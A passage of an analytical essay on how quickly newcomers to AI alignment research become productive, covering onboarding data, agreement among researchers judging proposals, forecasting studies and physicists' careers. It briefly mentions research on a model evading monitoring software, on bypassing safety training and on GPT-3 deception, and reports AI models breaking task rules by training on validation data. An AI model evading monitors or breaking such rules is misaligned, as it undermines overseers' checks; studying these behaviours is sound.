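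*My infant year as an AI researcher* (2025) describes a much faster start. A theoretical physicist left a postdoctoral post at Berkeley for a first job in AI, joining Anthropic on 1 October 2024 as research began for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The account describes the excitement of seeing one's research immediately affect the capability of a leading model, and Google DeepMind hired the physicist a year later. Anthropic's colleagues, tools and computing power probably explain part of the difference between the two physicists. But the second had also got through Anthropic's hiring process and was improving a model's capabilities, where a score soon shows whether a change has helped. Surge staff working on alignment would have the colleagues and tools, but they would often lack a score to show whether their changes had helped.

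People were moving into alignment research from other fields long before there was an established route. Daniel Ziegler had already gone from software engineering to OpenAI when he endorsed the advice in *Ryan Carey on how to transition from being a software engineer* (2019), which includes getting early feedback on one's research. Accounts this old probably overstate how much programming a newcomer must learn, because AI systems now write much of the code.

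### Learning a company's codebase

Developers who know machine learning can still struggle with a company's own software. According to yams and colleagues, many would "risk drowning" in a codebase as large as that of Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. Alignment researchers can avoid these codebases for only some projects. Replying to yams and colleagues, a member of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote that *Scaling Monosemanticity*, one of the team's best-known papers, would have been impossible without research engineers solving very hard engineering problems.

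METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has timed how much unfamiliar code slows people down. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), it compared how long real issues from one of its own code repositories took the repository's maintainers and outside contractors. METR drew the contractors from skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. On the four tasks with times for both groups, the contractors took roughly 5 to 18 times as long. One task was to add simple comments across ten files, which took a maintainer under five minutes and a contractor 93 minutes.

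Those ratios make the contractors look worse than they were. Maintainers took 5 minutes on three of the tasks and 20 on the fourth, while contractors took between 69 and 113. The contractors needed an extra 64 to 93 minutes on each task, however long it took a maintainer. This looks more like a fixed amount of time spent getting oriented than like working many times more slowly throughout. METR's staff also judged three of the four solutions good enough to accept, two of them without changes. If the pattern holds, newcomers will be slow in their first days but mostly correct, and they won't need all of that extra time again for every task in the same code.

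Four tasks are far too few to be sure of that, and METR didn't follow the contractors into a second week. METR was also measuring unfamiliarity with a particular codebase, not the effect of changing fields, although some contractors did lack general knowledge. They asked what DVC was (a tool for tracking versions of data) and "what is bootstrapping again?" Bootstrapping is a standard way to calculate error bars by repeatedly resampling the data.

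The contractors were also less reliable at checking work. When METR had both groups grade solutions, the maintainers' scores correlated with each other at 88–91%, but the contractors' at only 50–60%. A laboratory therefore can't expect newcomers to review each other's code well enough to replace review by experienced staff.

Software developers interviewed for *Effective team onboarding in Agile software development* (2019) generally felt settled in after two to six months, which gives some idea of how long the slow period lasts. One experienced developer felt confident after a month and in full control after two, while people with little work experience typically needed at least a month longer. These are self-assessments, and a developer may feel confident well before colleagues can rely on their work. *A Case Study of Onboarding in Software Teams* (2021) cites earlier research in which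 settling in could take over six months, even for developers who had moved from another team in the same company.

Those internal movers didn't have to learn a new employer's ways or a new science, but they still had to learn how their new team worked and what its software did. So a good part of the six months that yams and colleagues report could be the time it normally takes to settle into any software job.

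### One engineer's first year

In *Reflections on my first year of AI safety research* (2024), Jay Bailey, a software engineer from Brisbane, frankly describes what did and didn't carry over. He had almost no background in machine learning before he spent about five months studying it on a grant and then joined MATS. While waiting there for a project, he and another participant tested whether GPT-3 became better at deception when prompted to reason step by step. They found that it did, and they finished the experiment and write-up within a day or two.

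Interpretability research went badly for Bailey. In a two-week trial project, he struggled to keep up with a partner who had brought the idea and was doing most of the work. When they split up, Bailey had "no clue" what he was doing and gave up after a couple of days. He had already accepted six months of funding for another interpretability project, with Joseph Bloom, which also began with difficulties. Eventually they found that it worked for Bloom to list engineering tasks he had been putting off and for Bailey to do them. The analysis in their final write-up was almost entirely Bloom's, though Bailey had made or improved many of the figures.

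Bailey uses the economic idea of comparative advantage to explain why this helped. Suppose that in a day Bloom can produce five units of research or two of engineering, while Bailey can produce one of either. If Bloom works alone and divides his day equally, he produces 2.5 units of research and one of engineering. If Bailey does the unit of engineering, Bloom can spend the whole day on research and produce five units. So Bailey can double Bloom's research despite being worse at both jobs. The gain disappears if Bloom has to spend half the day explaining what he wants, which is why Bailey took on small tasks that needed little explanation.

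The UK government's AI task force then hired Bailey to work on evaluations, and according to his forum profile he spent eighteen months at what became the UK's AI Security Institute. His story fits the claim that execution carries over sooner than taste, since he was useful as an engineer while he was still lost as a researcher. But Bailey concluded that he wasn't suited to interpretability, so his account doesn't show whether he would have matured faster in an area that suited him better. Daniel Tan similarly felt reasonably competent after six months of interpretability work but hadn't got very far. He lists mediocre research taste among the causes, along with poor self-management and a lack of good mentors and collaborators.

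### When the code runs but the result is wrong

Software engineers usually learn of a mistake when a program crashes, a test fails or a customer complains. A researcher may get no such warning, as happened with the persona prompts in the probe project.

In another example, with invented numbers, a newcomer finds a direction in a model's activations that seems to correspond to lying. They subtract it while the model answers questions, and the share of false answers falls from 40% to 25%. The code has no bugs, and the effect shows up again on new questions. But the newcomer hasn't tried subtracting a random direction of the same size. When a colleague does, the share of false answers falls to 27%. Almost any disturbance that large makes this model refuse more questions, and refusals don't count as false answers. Only about 2 of the 15 percentage points could therefore be related to lying.

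Weak statistics can mislead people just as badly. Suppose a lie detector is right about 600 of 1,000 answers, where guessing would get half of them. If all the answers were independent, the standard error would be √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or 1.6 percentage points, which puts the detector more than six standard errors above chance. But suppose the newcomer collected 100 answers to each of only ten questions. Answers to the same question tend to be alike, so they carry less information than the same number of unrelated answers. The usual correction is

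effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

where *n* is the total number of answers, *m* is the number per question, and *ρ* is how strongly the detector's successes on the same question are correlated. If *ρ* is 0.3, the 1,000 answers are worth only about 33 independent ones. The standard error rises to 8.8 points, and the detector is barely more than one standard error above chance, which could easily be luck.

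METR handles this problem by resampling whole families of tasks, then tasks within them, then individual runs. One of the four issues it gave to contractors was to correct that calculation. The contractor spent 113 minutes on it and scored 0.25 out of 1, and this was the only one of the four solutions that METR couldn't accept without changes. We can't conclude much from a single attempt, but a good programmer may well need help with statistics.

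A newcomer who leaves out the random-direction control has executed the experiment badly if their instructions included it. If nobody had mentioned it, they executed the experiment well but lacked the tactical taste to see what else it needed. Jaffe and Sherburn distinguish their coding agent from their Researcher in much the same way.

Once a senior researcher puts a control on a checklist, including it is a matter of execution, but newcomers still have to follow the checklist. In every task, Jaffe and Sherburn forbade participants to train on the validation data, which are set aside for checking progress. Training on these data was the most common violation among the AI models' submissions that they rejected for breaking the rules, at 33%. They also kept a separate test set and never showed the Researcher its scores. A laboratory could guard against careless newcomers in the same way.

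Experimental scientists probably have an advantage in choosing controls that nobody has listed for them. The physicist who joined Anthropic compares current AI research to early work on heat, when people could establish Boyle's law, which relates a gas's pressure to its volume at a fixed temperature, without knowing what heat was. Anyone trained to hold the temperature fixed will ask what should be held fixed in an experiment on a language model. But until they have worked with models or somebody tells them, they won't know that a disturbed model may refuse more questions. Machine-learning engineers are more likely to know that, but *How to be an AI safety research engineer* warns that people in their field commonly overstate their results.

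### What takes weeks and what takes months

A good software engineer can probably write useful code for small, well-specified experiments within weeks. Bailey's experiment with GPT-3 took a day or two. He had studied for months beforehand, but prompting a model requires little of what he had studied. Current AI tools should shorten the time needed further, especially for scientists who program less well. Newcomers can also learn a written list of standard controls within weeks. Experienced scientists may be able to start writing usable reports just as soon, though these accounts don't really test that.

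The interviews with developers suggest that newcomers to a large company codebase are more likely to need two to six months before they can work independently. Learning to train large models probably also takes months for people without a background in machine learning, although the evidence is a handful of personal accounts. A laboratory with little time could give most surge staff self-contained projects on small, openly available models, outside its main codebase. It would then need its existing engineers, or experienced machine-learning engineers from elsewhere, to study its largest models.

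It is unclear how long newcomers take to start noticing missing controls that nobody told them to include, and whether scientists do this sooner than engineers. A laboratory could start to find out in an afternoon by giving each newcomer a finished experiment with one important control removed and asking whether they believe the result. Repeating the exercise every month with a different flaw would show how fast they improve and who can safely work with less supervision.

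## How well experienced researchers judge ideas

A laboratory can mark an exercise in spotting a missing control because whoever removed the control knows the answer. No one has such an answer for an untried research proposal, so people who want to measure taste in choosing ideas have mostly checked whether experienced researchers agree with each other. A few have waited until someone tried the ideas and then checked whose judgments were right.

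### Why judges can agree and still be wrong

Suppose two judges compare the same pairs of ideas, and one idea in each pair really is better. Whenever they disagree, exactly one of them is right, so their accuracy on those pairs averages 50%. If they agree on a share *A* of the pairs, their average accuracy over all pairs can't exceed (1 + *A*)/2, and it reaches that only if they are right every time they agree. Judges who agree on 53% of pairs can't average more than 76.5%.

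High agreement guarantees very little, though. Two judges who always prefer the idea with the more impressive mathematics will agree every time, but they will be right only as often as impressive mathematics happens to work. To infer accuracy from agreement, one has to assume that the judges make their mistakes independently. Two such judges with accuracy *a* agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

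*A* = *a*² + (1 − *a*)²

and 53% agreement would then mean that each is right about 62% of the time. Alignment researchers who have read the same papers and trained in the same programmes probably share some of their mistakes, in which case their accuracy is lower than this formula implies.

### Ten safety researchers rate 135 proposals

Baig and colleagues collected detailed data on how much alignment researchers agree. They started from 93 project proposals that full-time researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had written for Anthropic's four-month fellowship. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to infer questions that could have motivated those proposals, and then to write new proposals answering 45 such questions. They filtered 80 proposals per question down to three, which left 135 proposals of roughly 280 words each. One is a plan to test whether a model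 gets better at evading monitoring software after seeing the software's side effects, such as delays.

The ten raters had between six months and four years of experience in AI safety. They imagined themselves as mentors choosing projects for two fellows with four months and $15,000 of computing a month. They gave each proposal an overall score, from 1 for a typical language-model idea to 5 for one worthy of an experienced, full-time alignment researcher. Four raters judged each question, first alone, spending about six minutes on each proposal. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. For each question, they also recorded whether their confidence was weak, medium or strong.

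Baig and colleagues measured how often each rater agreed with the two raters in the other pair. Those two had not taken part in the rater's discussion, so persuasion could not have produced the agreement. Before discussion, raters agreed with the other pair on 53% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. For strong-confidence judgments after discussion, agreement was 68%.

Across all levels of confidence, agreement was 49% after discussion, slightly lower than before. Agreement rose only for strong-confidence judgments, from 59% to 68%, and these made up about a fifth of the comparisons. With 58 to 70 comparisons on each side, the nine-point rise is about one standard error, so it could be chance. Baig and colleagues also tried averaging the solo scores of discussion partners, which gave 57%, and they conclude that discussion adds something that averaging doesn't. That may be right, but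 it rests on similarly small numbers.

The choice of proposals may explain some of the low agreement. Of all scores, 72% were 2 or 3, so raters were often comparing proposals of similar quality, and they were instructed to expect many near-ties. Even someone with excellent taste may have to guess between two mediocre ideas.

Another result is harder to explain this way. In a separate exercise, researchers compared the model's proposals with paraphrased proposals by human experts, and each won about half the time. Baig and colleagues attribute this mostly to noise, because the raters also agreed with each other only about half the time. These raters had no discussion stage, and the style-matching rules may have favoured the model. Still, a reader with reliable taste should have been able to tell full-time researchers' proposals from a language model's, unless the model's were as good.

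In December 2025, the team also entered two proposals from an earlier system in a real selection round for the fellowship, without telling the selectors that a model had written them. One came 37th out of 74 and the other came last.

### How filtering raises agreement to 77%

Baig and colleagues wanted each pair in the final *TASTE* benchmark to have a clearly better proposal, so they kept a pair only if one rater was strongly confident about both proposals after discussion and scored them at least two points apart. They also paired proposals written for different questions, which gave them many more pairs. Often no other rater had scored both proposals in one of these pairs, so they took one score from each of two people.

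| Comparisons kept | Agreement | Number, without ties |
|---|---|---|
| Same question, solo judgments | 53% | 328 |
| Same question, strong confidence after discussion | 68% | 58 |
| The same, at least two points apart | 83% | 18 |
| Different questions, strong confidence after discussion | 64% | 830 |
| The same, at least two points apart | 79% | 135 |
| Final benchmark | 77% | 85 |

Filtering raises agreement without making anyone a better judge. If two people guess which of two parcels is heavier, they will agree more often on the pairs where one of them was sure and felt a large difference. Filtering makes sense for a test, which needs questions with clear answers. (The best AI model in *TASTE* matched the answers 60% of the time.) But the 77% covers only cases where somebody already saw a large difference, so a mentor choosing among ordinary proposals should expect agreement closer to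 the earlier rows.

The 77% also depends heavily on a few raters and proposals. One rater supplied 38 of the benchmark's 92 preferences, and four proposals appear ten times each. On the 52 pairs without those four proposals, agreement was about 70%. Baig and colleagues limited how often any proposal could appear, and when they randomly chose which pairs to drop to meet that limit, agreement varied between 70% and 82%.

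Baig and colleagues don't compare the raters by experience, though it varied widely enough to make that interesting. They list each rater's agreement under an anonymous number, without years of experience. Before discussion, agreement ranged from 45% to 61%. Each rater had only 12 to 53 comparisons, so chance alone could produce that spread even if all ten judged equally well.

### What the raters disagreed about

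Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had an AI model sort 129 disagreements by their main cause.

| Main cause | Share | What could resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| One rater misread the proposal | 17% | Careful reading |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% | A clearer proposal |
| One didn't know of relevant earlier work | 9% | A literature search |
| They differed on how well the proposal answered the question | 5% | Clearer instructions |
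| They had different expectations, for example about how well a technique would generalise | 23% | Sometimes an experiment |
| They weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently | 21% | Possibly nothing |
| Other | 19% | Unclear |

Better information would probably fix the causes in the top three rows, which account for about a third of the disagreements. This is encouraging for newcomers, who can read carefully and search the literature as well as anyone. Misreading was nearly twice as common as not knowing the earlier work, which is a reason to be wary of experts' hurried judgments.

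Another 44% of the disagreements came from different expectations or values. In one discussion, a rater liked a proposal to check whether methods for bypassing a model's safety training leave detectable traces, because it was a simple and necessary first step. Her partner thought it lacked novelty. Both explained themselves clearly and kept their original rankings. More experience might change what either expects an experiment to find, but there is no obvious reason it would make them value novelty equally.

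Overall, discussion didn't bring partners' scores closer to those of people outside the pair. This is a little puzzling, because partners had a chance to point out misreadings and missing papers. Misreadings may have affected few of the rankings, or partners may have persuaded each other of new mistakes as often as they corrected old ones.

The preferences that passed the filter mainly seem to favour novelty. Baig and colleagues asked five AI models which proposal in each pair was more novel, more important and more tractable. The raters' preferences correlated moderately with the models' scores for novelty (0.36 to 0.51), weakly with importance (0.07 to 0.23) and negatively with tractability (−0.29 to −0.42). These scores are models' opinions, so they are a rough guide at best. If they are roughly right, a newcomer could learn to match these researchers mostly by picking the less familiar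 idea, without learning anything about which ideas work.

### How conference reviewers compare

Reviewers at scientific conferences have a somewhat easier job, because they read finished papers with results. In 2014 and 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, sent some submissions to two separate committees. According to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023), the committees reached different decisions on 25.9% of these papers in 2014 and 23.0% in 2021.

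The committees of 2021 therefore agreed 77% of the time, the same figure as for the *TASTE* benchmark, but their agreement is less impressive. Both committees rejected most papers, so they would often have agreed by accident. If each had accepted 22.7% of papers at random, they would have agreed on about 65%. A standard correction is

corrected agreement = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

which gives 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement.

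| Judges | Observed | By chance | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TASTE* raters, solo | 53% | 50% | 0.06 |
| *TASTE* raters, strong confidence after discussion | 68% | 50% | 0.36 |
| *TASTE*, final benchmark | 77% | 50% | 0.54 |
| NeurIPS committees, 2014 | 74% | 64% | 0.28 |
| NeurIPS committees, 2021 | 77% | 65% | 0.35 |
| Individual reviewers comparing two papers | 61% | 50% | 0.22 |

The last row comes from *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which used reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences to measure how often two reviewers preferred the same paper from a pair. This is the closest match to the *TASTE* comparisons. Reviewers who could see the results still agreed only 61% of the time, so 53% agreement after six minutes with an untested proposal is not very surprising.

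*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) reports that in 2014 the NeurIPS committees agreed on only about half of the papers they accepted, compared with 23.5% by chance. Committees agreed even less about which papers were outstanding. Of the papers that both 2021 committees reviewed, one committee chose 29 for talks or other special attention and the other chose 25, with only three in common. A laboratory trying to pick the best of several good projects should expect similar disagreement.

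Bao and colleagues also asked 6,749 scientists in biology, medicine, chemistry and the social sciences to rate AI-written hypotheses based on the scientists' own recent papers. The scientists were more willing to adopt a hypothesis if it resembled their own, and judged it more likely to be true, even though they found it less novel. Because of this bias, researchers who work on similar things and already have similar ideas would tend to agree about which new ideas are good, even when their judgments are inaccurate. When choosing projects for many newcomers, a senior researcher might favour variations on their own work, and close colleagues who checked the choices would find this hard to notice.

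### Predicting which of two ideas works better

To measure how accurately people judge ideas, researchers need ideas that someone has already tried. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, took theirs from conference papers. Each question describes a goal and two methods, such as two ways of getting a model to ignore its safety training, and the task is to predict which did better on more of the paper's benchmarks. Both methods always come from the same paper, because two papers may have tested their methods under different conditions.

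Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers, five for each of five topics in language-model research, one of which was alignment. About two-thirds had published on their assigned topic. The researchers spent an average of nine minutes on each question, and each group of five voted on its share of 45 pairs of ideas. The majority was right on 22 pairs, or 48.9%, which is about what guessing would give.

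Forty-five pairs are too few to establish that experts are guessing. The 95% margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way, so the groups could still be right 60% of the time in the long run, though much higher accuracy is unlikely. Voting should also have made the groups more accurate than their individual members. If five people are each right 60% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority is right 68% of the time. Either these experts were individually right less than 60% of the time, or they tended to make the same mistakes.

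Wen and colleagues found some evidence of a common mistake among experts, who often favoured the more mathematically complex method in pairs where it had failed. The experts' judgments also matched their own group's majority 75.1% of the time, but five people tossing coins would match theirs about 69% of the time, because each person's vote counts towards the majority.

Wen and colleagues also looked at the best expert on each topic, and together these experts scored 60.0%. The researchers chose them by their answers to the same questions, so the figure includes luck. Topics had nine pairs on average, and if five people guessed independently on nine pairs, the best score would average about 69%. The 60% is therefore no evidence that a few of the experts had real foresight.

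The task was also harder than many of the choices that researchers make every day, because it didn't include the weak ideas that a good researcher rejects in a minute. A method that appears in a conference paper, even as a baseline, has usually passed several rounds of selection. Its inventors thought it worth finishing, and someone thought it worth comparing with another method.

A simple model shows how much this can matter. Suppose the quality of ideas follows a normal curve, and so do the errors in a judge's impressions of them. If *r* is the correlation between impression and quality, then

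accuracy on pairs = 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

If a judge's errors are as large as the spread of quality among all ideas, *r* is 0.71 and accuracy is 75%. If published ideas vary only a third as much in quality, the same size of error gives an *r* of 0.32 and an accuracy of 60%. So researchers who judge published ideas poorly may still judge ordinary ones usefully. How much better they would do on ordinary ideas depends on how similar published ideas are in quality, which the study didn't measure.

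The results of AI experiments seem to be at least partly predictable, so practice might help researchers judge ideas. Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1, a model from OpenAI, on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs and gave it a tool for finding related papers. It was right on 29 of the experts' 45 pairs, or 64.4%. Its lead over the experts could be luck, since there were so few pairs, but it also reached 77% on all 1,585 test pairs. Without the training it had scored around 52%.

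So descriptions of ideas, at least in published work, contain clues to which idea will win, and a learner can pick up these clues from enough examples. This meets Kahneman and Klein's condition that an environment must be regular enough to learn. The experts may have had too little practice. A researcher who finishes four projects a year would need 1,500 years to see 6,000 outcomes from their own work, although reading other people's results makes up for some of that.

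The model might instead have learned quirks of published papers, so Wen and colleagues tested whether it relied on superficial features such as length, recency or the names of famous laboratories. The model did well on these tests, but they couldn't rule out every shortcut. It was also right 63.6% of the time on 33 unpublished ideas, but that is again too few cases to conclude much from.

### Scores before and after execution

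In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) paid 43 researchers to each carry out a randomly assigned idea for a new way of prompting language models. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the other 24. The researchers spent 103 hours on average and each wrote a short paper. Reviewers who didn't know where the ideas came from scored the papers, and Si and colleagues compared these scores with those that other reviewers had given the ideas in an earlier study, before anyone had carried them out.

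| Average score out of 10 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness, human ideas | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Effectiveness, AI ideas | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Excitement, human ideas | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Excitement, AI ideas | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Overall, human ideas | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| Overall, AI ideas | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Reviewers clearly preferred the AI's ideas before anyone had carried them out. After execution, the human ideas scored higher, though not by enough to rule out chance. Scores for the AI's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on every measure used in both studies, so the reviewers had overrated the AI's ideas in particular.

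Reviewers' comments help explain why. Before the ideas were carried out, many reviewers assumed that a method would work and asked how interesting that would be. Afterwards, nearly all discussed whether it had worked, and they noticed problems that hadn't been visible in the proposal, such as missing comparisons with previous work, unsuitable metrics and high computing costs. One AI-written idea excited reviewers partly because it included a study with native speakers of several languages. The researcher who carried it out replaced the speakers with an AI judge to save time and money, and a reviewer then criticised the lack of human evaluation. Researchers replaced human evaluation in this way for six of the AI's ideas, but excluding those ideas from the analysis didn't change the main result.

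Scores given to human ideas before execution only weakly predicted their scores afterward, with a correlation of 0.16 for overall scores and 0.02 for effectiveness. The average scores for human ideas stayed fairly stable, but this doesn't show that reviewers can judge human proposals, because averages can stay the same while the ranking changes. Among AI ideas, the correlation for excitement was −0.32, so proposals rated more exciting tended to become papers rated somewhat less exciting.

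These correlations are imprecise, since with 19 ideas a measured value of 0.16 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.6. Different reviewers scored the ideas and the papers, and reviewers often disagree even when they read the same thing, so some of the mismatch comes from changing reviewers. The later scores are also opinions, though informed ones. Si and colleagues have shown that experts can be confidently wrong about a whole class of ideas, and have found little sign that experts can pick out the best ideas within a class, but these results don't show that judging ideas on paper is useless.

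The result also affects how to read *TASTE*, because a language model wrote all of its proposals, and ideas of that kind looked much better on paper than in practice. Baig and colleagues used a newer model and filtered its output heavily, so their proposals may have fewer hidden flaws. But nobody has carried them out, and the raters might have agreed only about which proposals sounded best.

### Forecasts of experiments outside AI

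Behavioural economists have studied forecasts from a much larger group of experts. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) ran an online experiment in which nearly 10,000 people pressed two keys alternately for ten minutes to score points. The 18 versions of the instructions differed in one paragraph, which offered, for example, a bonus of 10 cents per 100 points or a comparison with other participants. Before publishing any results, DellaVigna and Pope told 208 academic experts the results for three versions and asked them to forecast the other 15.

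The experts' average forecasts had a correlation of 0.77 with the results and were more accurate than those of 96% of the individual experts. Averaging the forecasts of only five experts helped a lot. A single expert's ranking of the 15 versions had a correlation of about 0.4 with the true ranking. By the formula for pairs given earlier, this corresponds to picking the more effective of two versions a little under two-thirds of the time.

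Undergraduates, business students and online workers ranked the versions as well as the experts did. The experts were better at predicting how many points people would score, but someone choosing which intervention to try mostly needs the ranking. Academic rank, citations and field made no difference to the experts' accuracy, though the experts had expected them to.

Past accuracy was a better guide to who would forecast well. DellaVigna and Pope predicted who would do well on some versions of an experiment from their accuracy on other versions, their effort and their confidence. The top fifth of undergraduates and doctoral students chosen this way beat the experts by 15%. A laboratory could try this with surge staff by having them all forecast the results of small experiments before running them. After a few weeks, it would have evidence of each person's tactical judgment that doesn't depend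 on reputation.

The results may not carry over to alignment. Most people know something about what motivates them to do a dull task, but hardly anyone has everyday experience of a model's activations, so experts could have a bigger advantage there. DellaVigna and Pope add that experts might do better in less artificial settings or with more than a few minutes to think. Averaging may also help less in alignment. It removes errors that differ from person to person but not a mistake that everyone makes, as the votes in the study by Wen and colleagues suggest.

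### Whether taste shows in steering a project

A defender of research taste could accept all of these results and argue that they measure the wrong thing. After approving a plan, a good researcher usually looks at the first results, notices anything odd, and changes the method or stops. In the probe project, most of the decisions that needed taste came after the team had settled on its topic.

To keep the comparison fair, Si and colleagues let the people running each project change details such as datasets and baselines, about three per project, but not the central method. Someone with good taste might have seen after two weeks that the method was failing and switched to a better one. The study therefore measures how well reviewers predict the outcome of a fixed plan, though most research plans change along the way.

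Steering projects after they start could easily matter more than picking them well. In an invented example, half of all proposed projects are good, and each takes 12 weeks to finish. One researcher picks good projects 60% of the time and finishes every project, so they complete 2.4 good ones in 48 weeks. Another cannot judge proposals and picks at random, but looks hard at the early results. After three weeks, this researcher drops every bad project and, by mistake, one in five good ones. Their projects then take 6.6 weeks on average, so in 48 weeks they get through about seven and complete 2.9 good ones.

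This defence is plausible, but it has been tested less than the claim that experts can rate proposals. Jaffe and Sherburn ran the closest test with people, using only problems that can be scored quickly. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tests AI models instead, with 502 two-choice questions about long research and engineering tasks. To test this in alignment, somebody would need to show several researchers the same half-finished project, ask each whether to continue, change or stop it, and then follow more than one of their suggestions.

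The defence also applies only to decisions where useful evidence arrives along the way. A team can learn within weeks that its probe detects persona prompts, but not whether probes are the right approach to deception in future systems. Steering therefore helps with tactical taste and with choices that fall between tactical and strategic, but does little for strategic taste.

Senior researchers who advise many newcomers may not get to steer much either. If they have to make 160 decisions in three months on top of their own work, they will make many of them by reading a short summary, in conditions similar to those of the *TASTE* raters. A laboratory would probably do better to have them spend less time ranking proposals and more time reviewing early results. It could start more small projects than it intends to finish, ask two senior researchers to look at each one's raw results after a few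 weeks, and stop the projects that neither would continue.

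## Whether judgment improves with years and survives a change of field

A laboratory that lets senior researchers decide which projects to stop assumes that years in the field have made them better judges. In DellaVigna and Pope's forecasting study, senior academics were no better at forecasting than junior ones. Someone could test the assumption in alignment by asking the same researchers to rank proposals every year for ten years and having other people carry the proposals out, but few alignment researchers have worked in the field for that long. Publication records in older fields go back more than a century and give a rough idea of whether scientists' work improves with experience and what happens when they change direction.

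### When physicists publish their best paper

Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, studied 2,887 physicists who had published in the Physical Review journals over at least 20 years. For each physicist, they identified the paper with the most citations ten years after publication and noted where it fell in the sequence of that person's papers. It was equally likely to be the first, the last or any in between, whereas it should usually come late if physicists spent decades learning to choose better problems. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for his first published paper, and John Fenn published his prize-winning work after Yale had forced him to retire.

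Most physicists publish their most cited paper in their first 20 years, and the most successful ones get more citations per paper as their careers go on. Sinatra and colleagues attribute both patterns to productivity. When they shuffled the citation counts among each physicist's papers and kept the publication dates fixed, the resulting careers looked just like the real ones. Someone who writes more papers in a given year has more chances of a big success that year, even if their judgment hasn't improved.

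By a rough calculation, this test could detect even a 20% improvement. Suppose a physicist writes 50 papers, the last 25 typically earn twice as many citations as the first 25, and luck varies as much as Sinatra and colleagues estimate. The most-cited paper would then come from the second half about 85% of the time. If the later papers typically earned only 20% more citations, that share would be about 60%. Either pattern would be obvious in a sample of nearly 3,000 physicists.

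### A stable factor and a lot of luck

Physicists still differ greatly from one another. Sinatra and colleagues describe this with a simple model:

*c* = *Q* × *p*

Here *c* is the number of citations a paper has after ten years, *p* is the luck of the project, and *Q* is a factor specific to the scientist that stays constant throughout a career. Their example compares three physicists with about 100 papers each, whose *Q* values were 9.99, 3.31 and 1.49. A middling project, with a *p* of about 2.5, would bring them roughly 25, 8 and 4 citations. A very lucky project, with a *p* of 20, would bring the third physicist 30 citations, more than the first gets from a middling one, but they estimate that only about one project in sixty is that lucky.

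To check that *Q* is stable, Sinatra and colleagues calculated it separately for the first and second halves of the work of 823 physicists with at least 50 papers each. For 95% of them, the two values differed no more than they would if their papers were shuffled. *Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) reports that the best work is also randomly timed in other creative careers, and the same model fits those careers well.

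*Q* can reflect skill at choosing projects as well as skill at carrying them out. Sinatra and colleagues describe *p* as the potential of a randomly chosen project and *Q* as what the scientist makes of it. But a physicist who always chose projects twice as promising would have the same citation record as one who got twice as much out of ordinary projects. The stability of *Q* counts against gradual improvement in either skill, because that should have raised *Q*. However, a gain in one skill could be offset by a loss elsewhere, as when a senior physicist chooses better problems than before but has less time to work on them.

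A constant *Q* may also be too simple to describe one person's career. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) accepts that the model explains differences between people, but argues that it doesn't capture how the impact of one person's work changes over time. If people have runs of unusually successful work, their judgment might improve for some years and then get worse again, rather than improve steadily.

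### Training that came before the first paper

Citations are a doubtful measure of judgment, for reasons that came up with *TastyBench* and Wei's advice on promotion. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) adds that scientists copy about 80% of their citations from other papers' reference lists, and shows that an extended model of random copying could also explain why some scientists repeatedly produce highly cited papers. Well-known scientists probably attract citations partly because of their reputation, which should favour their later papers, so a flat citation record could hide some decline in judgment.

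The sample was also limited to physicists who had published for 20 years without a gap of more than five. Sinatra and colleagues found the same pattern when they relaxed these rules, but people who left physics after two or three papers have hardly any record to analyse. It is therefore hard to tell whether their judgment would have improved with time or whether they left because it wasn't improving.

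The most serious limitation for planning a surge is that the record starts with a physicist's first paper. By then most physicists have studied the subject for years, and often a supervisor has chosen the problem. Surge staff would be at an earlier stage. The physics data are therefore good evidence that trained researchers don't need another ten or twenty years to reach their best, but they don't show how much people learn in their first two or three years.

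Experience with a particular topic may matter more than years in science. In *Specialisation and experience of research teams*, Alnor (2026) used nearly a million biomedical papers to compare a team's experience, meaning how much it has worked on a topic, with its specialisation, meaning the share of its work on that topic. A professor with 25 of 50 papers on heart transplants has more experience of the topic than a postdoc with five out of five, but is less specialised. Teams with more of either were more likely to write a paper among the 5% most cited, and the relationship was markedly stronger for experience.

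This doesn't contradict the physics result, since a physicist 30 years into a career may have only recently taken up the topic of a new paper. Alnor points out that experience could help because people learn the topic or because others working on it get to know them. Only the first is a gain in judgment or skill. He also adds up the experience of everyone on a team, so a newcomer who joins three experienced colleagues is on an experienced team from the first day.

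### What a change of direction costs

People who change fields lose much of this topic experience at once. Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, measured how far researchers move and how well their work then does, using 37 million papers. For each paper, they compared the journals it cites with the journals its author had cited over the previous three years. They express the difference as a pivot size, which is one minus the cosine similarity of the two lists:

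pivot size = 1 − (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

where **a** and **b** count how often the old and new work cites each journal. A researcher who cites the same journals in the same proportions has a pivot size of 0, and one who cites none of the old journals has a pivot size of 1. If someone used to cite two journals equally, and now cites one of those and one new journal equally, the pivot size is 0.5.

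| Outcome | Smallest pivots | Largest pivots |
|---|---|---|
| Citations compared with the average for the field and year | About 30% above | About 55% below |
| Average rank by citations | 58th percentile | 36th percentile |
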